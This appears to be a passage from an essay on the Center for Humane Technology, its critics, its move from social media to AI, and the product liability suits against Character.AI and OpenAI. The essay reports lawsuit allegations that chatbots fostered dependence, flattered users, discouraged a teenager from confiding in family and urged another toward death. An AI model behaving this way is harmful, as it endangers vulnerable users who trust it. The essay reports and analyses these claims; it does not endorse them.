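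Haugen's disclosures are a strong rival explanation. In October 2021, CHT itself wrote that social media had reached its "Big Tobacco moment", "largely thanks to the courage of one woman". Lawyers trying to show that a company knew about a danger can do more with its internal documents than with interviews with former employees. The film probably made the public and politicians more receptive to Haugen's disclosures, but it is hard to say how much difference it made.

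### Helpless users and repentant insiders

Newton's article quotes an unnamed executive at one of the big platforms, who had complained to Wired that "Tristan sees humans as pawns incapable of managing their own lives." The executive imagined Harris reviewing a restaurant and accusing the cook of adding flavour to make customers return.

Harris replies to this kind of objection that talk of self-control hides an "asymmetry of power", as he also argued about YouTube. Facebook uses every click and "like" to build a model of each user, which he calls a voodoo doll, and a restaurant has nothing similar. This is a good answer to the restaurant joke, but it shows only that the company has an advantage, not how often it overcomes a user's self-control. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that addiction accounts for about a third of social media use. Their estimate falls between the two positions,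 because a third is far too much to dismiss but leaves most use unexplained by addiction.

Other critics disliked CHT's choice of speakers. One attendee at the 2019 launch called it "the most offensive event I have ever been to", partly because it centred designers and engineers. Soon after the film came out, *To Understand Facebook Today, Read Its Earliest Critics* (McNeil, 2020) drew attention to people who had objected much sooner. Jenny Odell, who wrote *How to Do Nothing*, told KQED that projects like Time Well Spent still assume "a life can be optimized". CHT's 2019 statement supports her criticism, because in it CHT asked for an AI "sidekick" that would work "like a GPS for life".

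CHT treats its people's background as a strength, and its page *What We Do* describes them as "insiders working toward meaningful change" with access to decision-makers. Newton saw the point of this, because Harris was trying to reach people who already worked at the platforms. But knowing how a notification works doesn't make former designers authorities on polarisation or teenage depression. CHT has made at least a small concession to the criticism. When Carlton and Bridge relaunched its newsletter in February 2022, they promised in *A New Take on Our Newsletter* to "amplify voices that may get missed".

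### From social media to AI

In the same newsletter, CHT announced that it was widening its focus from the harms of technology to the "runaway, underlying systems" behind them, such as an economy that depends on endless growth. That week, Harris and Raskin discussed doubts about their work in a podcast episode, *Here's Our Plan And We Don't Know* (2022). A diagnosis this broad is difficult to campaign on because there is no obvious bill against endless growth that voters could ask for, as they could ask for a law against autoplay.

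CHT found a more definite subject in AI. In March 2023, Harris and Raskin gave a talk in San Francisco called "The AI Dilemma", which CHT put online. They described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, through the algorithms that choose what people see, and said that humanity had lost. They described chatbots and other systems that generate text and images as the second contact. They asked for a slower public release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

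They moved early because social media had become entangled with elections, journalism and the economy before anyone regulated it. Harris had made a related point in 2019, that "medieval institutions" were too slow to stay in control of "godlike technology". CHT now says that it raises the alarm about new dangers "as soon as they begin to surface in society". This follows from its experience with Facebook, because a business model is easier to change before a company's income depends on it. However, early warnings have less evidence behind them, so CHT has to rely more on forecasts and on the comparison with social media.

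Harris and Raskin presented their message in Oprah Winfrey's 2024 television special on AI and later at a town hall with a studio audience for her podcast. Both also appear in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), in which a father-to-be asks experts about the dangers and promise of AI. Harris has said he hopes it will have the same global impact as *The Social Dilemma*.

In that earlier film, CHT's founders could describe things they had worked on themselves. Harris had been at Google, and Raskin invented the "infinite scroll", according to the podcast notes for Utopias' *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?* Neither made his name by building chatbots, so on AI they speak mainly as people who saw an earlier technology go wrong. The strength of their case therefore depends on how well the comparison between the two technologies holds.

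## Lawsuits and legislation, 2019 to 2026

On 25 June 2019, two months after the "human downgrading" launch, Harris testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In 2017 he had mentioned governments only in passing, but he told the senators that he had tried and failed to change Google from the inside, and that companies had changed only under pressure from policymakers, shareholders and the media. "We cannot rely on the companies alone," he wrote in his statement to the Senate Commerce Committee.

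### The fiduciary proposal

Platforms treat their relationship with users as a contract between equals, in which users accept the terms of service and are then responsible for how much time they spend. Harris thought that treating it this way hid the same asymmetry of power that he saw in YouTube's recommendations. CHT's 2019 agenda already included a fiduciary duty, and he now argued for it by comparing platforms to therapists, lawyers and priests. He asked the senators to imagine a priest whose only income came from selling other people access to the confession booth.

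In written answers printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), Harris said that a fiduciary duty would make the platforms' advertising model illegal. A lawyer, for example, has this duty and may not use a client's secrets to steer the client towards whatever a third party is paying for. Harris told Bye a month later that the duty "kills the business model". He did not tell the senators who would pay for services that two billion people used for free.

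He also suggested a milder rule, borrowed from the regulation of energy companies. A technology company would keep its profit from a basic amount of use, and the rest would fund more diverse media and research on humane technology. Suppose an app earns a tenth of a cent per minute and may keep what it earns from each person's first 20 minutes a day. Someone who stays for 50 minutes brings in 5 cents, but the company keeps only 2, the same as if that person had left after 20 minutes. The company would gain nothing by holding people longer, but it would still profit from daily visits, so Snapchat would have little reason to drop its streaks.

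Harris was less hopeful about giving users more choice. The subcommittee's chairman, John Thune, was drafting a bill to let people switch off personalised algorithms, but Harris expected most people to leave them on because they save time. He did support a bill to ban the sale of loot boxes, which are randomly selected virtual prizes, in children's games, but Congress never passed it.

He had told Axios in April that change could come far faster if the law made Google and Facebook pay for the harm their products cause. Campaigners could try this without a new law from Congress, because American courts already make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Liability also deals with the competition problem, since rivals face the same risk of being sued.

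### CHT's current strategy and its four policy aims

In *How Change Happens*, CHT now describes its work as a loop with two parts, "creating clarity" and "transforming incentives". Public awareness work explains how business models and design choices cause harm. Policy work and litigation then change what companies gain or lose by those choices. CHT writes in *Policy* that an informed public provides the "engaged constituencies" needed for lasting political change. Lawsuits can also inform the public, because they give journalists a particular family and product to write about.

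CHT's ranking of leverage points had put regulation below business models and public attitudes. The loop doesn't require CHT to choose between them. Its policy team has four aims:

- Liability and duties of care. CHT wants AI to meet the safety standards that people expect of other products, with clear rules about who is accountable when a company fails to take reasonable care.
- No humanising of AI. CHT wants design choices and laws that keep a clear difference between people and machines, because it thinks that chatbots with human qualities manipulate users' trust.
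- Personal protections. People should have stronger rights over their personal information and over how technology affects their work and relationships.
- Whistleblower protections. Technology workers should be able to speak out about safety risks without losing their legal protection. Harris had already endorsed this idea in his 2019 answers to the Senate.

The first aim, a duty of care, is weaker than what Harris asked for in 2019. In his testimony he used "fiduciary" and "duty of care" as if they meant the same thing, but a duty of care only requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Legislators are more likely to accept such a duty, but companies could still sell advertising, which would leave in place much of the business model that Harris blamed for the harm.

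### How a product liability suit is meant to work

A successful suit would go through five steps:

1. The lawyers allege that a defective design caused the harm. Under strict liability they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Under negligence, which they usually claim as well, they must show that the company should have foreseen the danger. Tiffany Brown, a lawyer at the nonprofit Tech Justice Law, explained the difference between a book and a chatbot on the podcast Margin of Thought. Few people would expect a book to cause a mental health crisis, she said, but a company can foresee trouble when a 12-year-old talks to a chatbot that pretends to be human. She also argued that a warning isn't enough to escape liability, just as a carmaker can't excuse a car that falls apart on the highway by saying that it sometimes doesn't work.
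2. They direct the claim at the design, to avoid two defences. One is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The other is Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Meta used the second defence against the states that sued it in 2023, as Cybersecurity for Democracy reported. It should be harder for a chatbot company to use, because the company's own system writes the replies.
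3. If the judge allows the case to continue, each side has to hand over relevant documents. This is called discovery. The public learned about Facebook's research because Haugen chose to disclose it, whereas discovery doesn't depend on an employee's courage.
4. Damages and legal fees make unsafe designs more expensive. Suppose a safeguard would prevent five serious injuries a year but cost the company $10 million in lost use. If one victim in five wins $5 million, leaving the safeguard out costs $5 million a year on average, and the company saves money by doing so. If three in five win, it costs $15 million, and the safeguard is the cheaper choice.
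5. The ruling influences later cases. Other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's opinion, though lawyers can cite it. An appeal court's decision binds the courts below it, so companies that nobody has sued yet have a reason to change their products.

### *Garcia* and the end of Character.AI as an independent company

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. Garcia claimed wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. She also sued the app's two founders and Google, which she said had helped develop and finance it.

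CHT says in *Policy in Action* that it "helped launch" this case and the one against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represented Garcia, and CHT was their expert consultant, not a party to the suit. According to its *Litigation Case Study* on Character.AI, CHT researched the app's design, taught the lawyers how the technology worked and looked for similar risks in other chatbots. It also worked on publicity. CHT argued that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, had led the company to release a product with few safeguards.

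In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the suit go ahead, except for the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). On the main question, the law firm Winston & Strawn says she treated the app as a product if the alleged defect lies in its design, but not if it lies in the ideas or expressions within the app.

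Her ruling on free speech was more tentative. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that she added "at this stage" in that section's heading. Garcia's lawyers describe the ruling more firmly, as a conclusion that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. Conway also hadn't decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, because at this point in a case a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the law would then support the claim.

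In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided those questions. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were not disclosed and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

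Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits probably contributed, but his statement doesn't show how much.

Character.ai's chatbots will probably keep running under a new owner, though the court must still approve the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a buyer that had bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The company had already changed its policy for teenagers during Garcia's suit, but she said the change came "too late".

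### *Raine* and the other suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. He had first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. According to CHT's *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam did and discouraged him from talking to his family.

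The Raines claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The law firm Edelson and Tech Justice Law represent them. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), as the group was then called, said the family expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. CHT had a smaller role than in *Garcia*, consulting only on the launch of the case. It gave technical advice and explained to the media how flattery, memory and human-like design had contributed to the harm.

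On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. The timing suggests the company was responding to the publicity, though it had probably started some of the work on the safeguards earlier.

Officials also took notice of the case quickly. In September the attorneys general of California and Delaware mentioned Adam in a letter to OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor their chatbots' effects on children, and one commissioner began his statement with Adam's story. These mentions are good evidence that the suit influenced the officials. CHT credits high-profile cases like *Garcia* for the chatbot bills that seven states introduced in 2025, but legislators had other reasons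 to act, including the rapid spread of chatbots.

By late 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI was liable for Adam's death. In February, a California judge granted a petition to coordinate similar suits, which allows one court to handle the questions they share (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

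The number of suits continues to grow. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled with states in August. Earlier in the year, a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable (Tech Justice Law, *Ensuring AI Safety*). The settlement and the verdict make it more plausible that plaintiffs can win a case about design. But a chatbot's alleged defects often appear in the words it produces, whereas a social media company can change autoplay without changing any video.

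### Free speech and California's design code

CHT has faced the same problem in defending legislation. In 2022, California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which would require online platforms to consider how their designs affect children's privacy and safety. NetChoice, a lobbying group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, sued, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the law in 2023 because it might violate the First Amendment.

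That December, CHT joined more than 60 experts and advocacy groups in supporting the law before an appeals court. It argued in *CHT Files Amicus Brief Highlighting the Importance of Design* that the judge had overlooked the difference between speech and the computer code that structures a product. Because programmers' choices shape what children experience, CHT argued, a state must be able to regulate code and data to protect them. CHT also wanted rules about safe design because it expected rules about particular outcomes to become obsolete quickly. In March 2025 Freeman ruled against the law for a second time, as Tech Justice Law reported.

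Critics of the *Garcia* ruling think the distinction between design and speech is too convenient. The free-speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis "cursory". The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argued in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she had got the question wrong. Precedent partly supports them. In discussing Character.AI's defence, AEI noted that courts had often dismissed claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Character.AI also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's messages.

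Conway answered that the company had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model are speech at all. CHT argues that design can be regulated separately from speech. This works well for features such as an age check or a pause after two hours, which a court could require without deciding what a character may say. The argument is weaker for the central event in *Garcia*, when a character told Sewell to "come home" to her. A rule against such a message is partly a rule about words, even if its purpose is safety. CHT's aim of stopping companies from humanising AI has the same weakness, because a chatbot seems human largely through what it says. A requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine would probably be easier to defend than a ban on affectionate language.

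### Slow courts and private settlements

Lawsuits also take a long time. Brown called both Congress and the legal system "immensely slow". She expected it to take two or three more years to learn whether these legal theories succeed, and about five to see how product liability applies to generative AI. In that time, companies may release several new models, and different states may pass different rules.

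Settlements are a further problem for a strategy that depends on precedent. Garcia's case ended 15 months after it began, without a verdict or an appeal, so Conway's opinion binds no other judge. The terms are secret, so other companies can't easily estimate what a similar design might cost them. The public may also never see the documents that a trial would have revealed.

Garcia and CHT also had different interests at this point. A family may reasonably prefer compensation and an end to the case over years of appeals, and its lawyers have to follow its wishes even if a campaign would gain more from a trial. This is less of a problem when there are many plaintiffs, since only one has to refuse a settlement and win on appeal. The settlement may also have deterred other companies somewhat, because they could see that Google had preferred to pay.

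### Whether liability reaches the larger risks

CHT warns about harm to individual users, "runaway AI" and the misuse of openly available models. It argues that these concerns are connected. In its view, the race to AGI led to Character.AI's design, and a precedent about chatbots could affect all AI products. If companies have to pay damages for releasing products too early, they have a reason to test all their systems more carefully.

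Some suits already concern people other than the user. Edelson (2026) describes cases over a school shooting in Canada, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the police about the shooter's account. If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will have a financial reason to prevent violence against third parties.

The argument is weaker for very large or diffuse harms. A plaintiff has to show that a particular product injured a particular person, which is hard to do for political polarisation or a gradual loss of trust. A company also can't pay more than it has. The two winning bids for Character.AI's assets came to a little over $52 million, so a start-up of that size would lose about as much from a disaster that cost $100 million as from one that cost $50 billion. Suing a rich partner such as Google helps only if the partner shares responsibility.

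Liability also comes after the harm, which is a serious limitation if the harm is irreversible. Two of CHT's other proposals could work earlier. Protected whistleblowers could report a danger before a system is released, and legislators could write a duty of care that a regulator enforces in advance. For the biggest threats, CHT says its policy team is following the risks and "poised to move quickly when the political moment ripens". It accepts that these threats often appear before anyone can act on a solution, so for now this part of its strategy depends mainly on public warnings.
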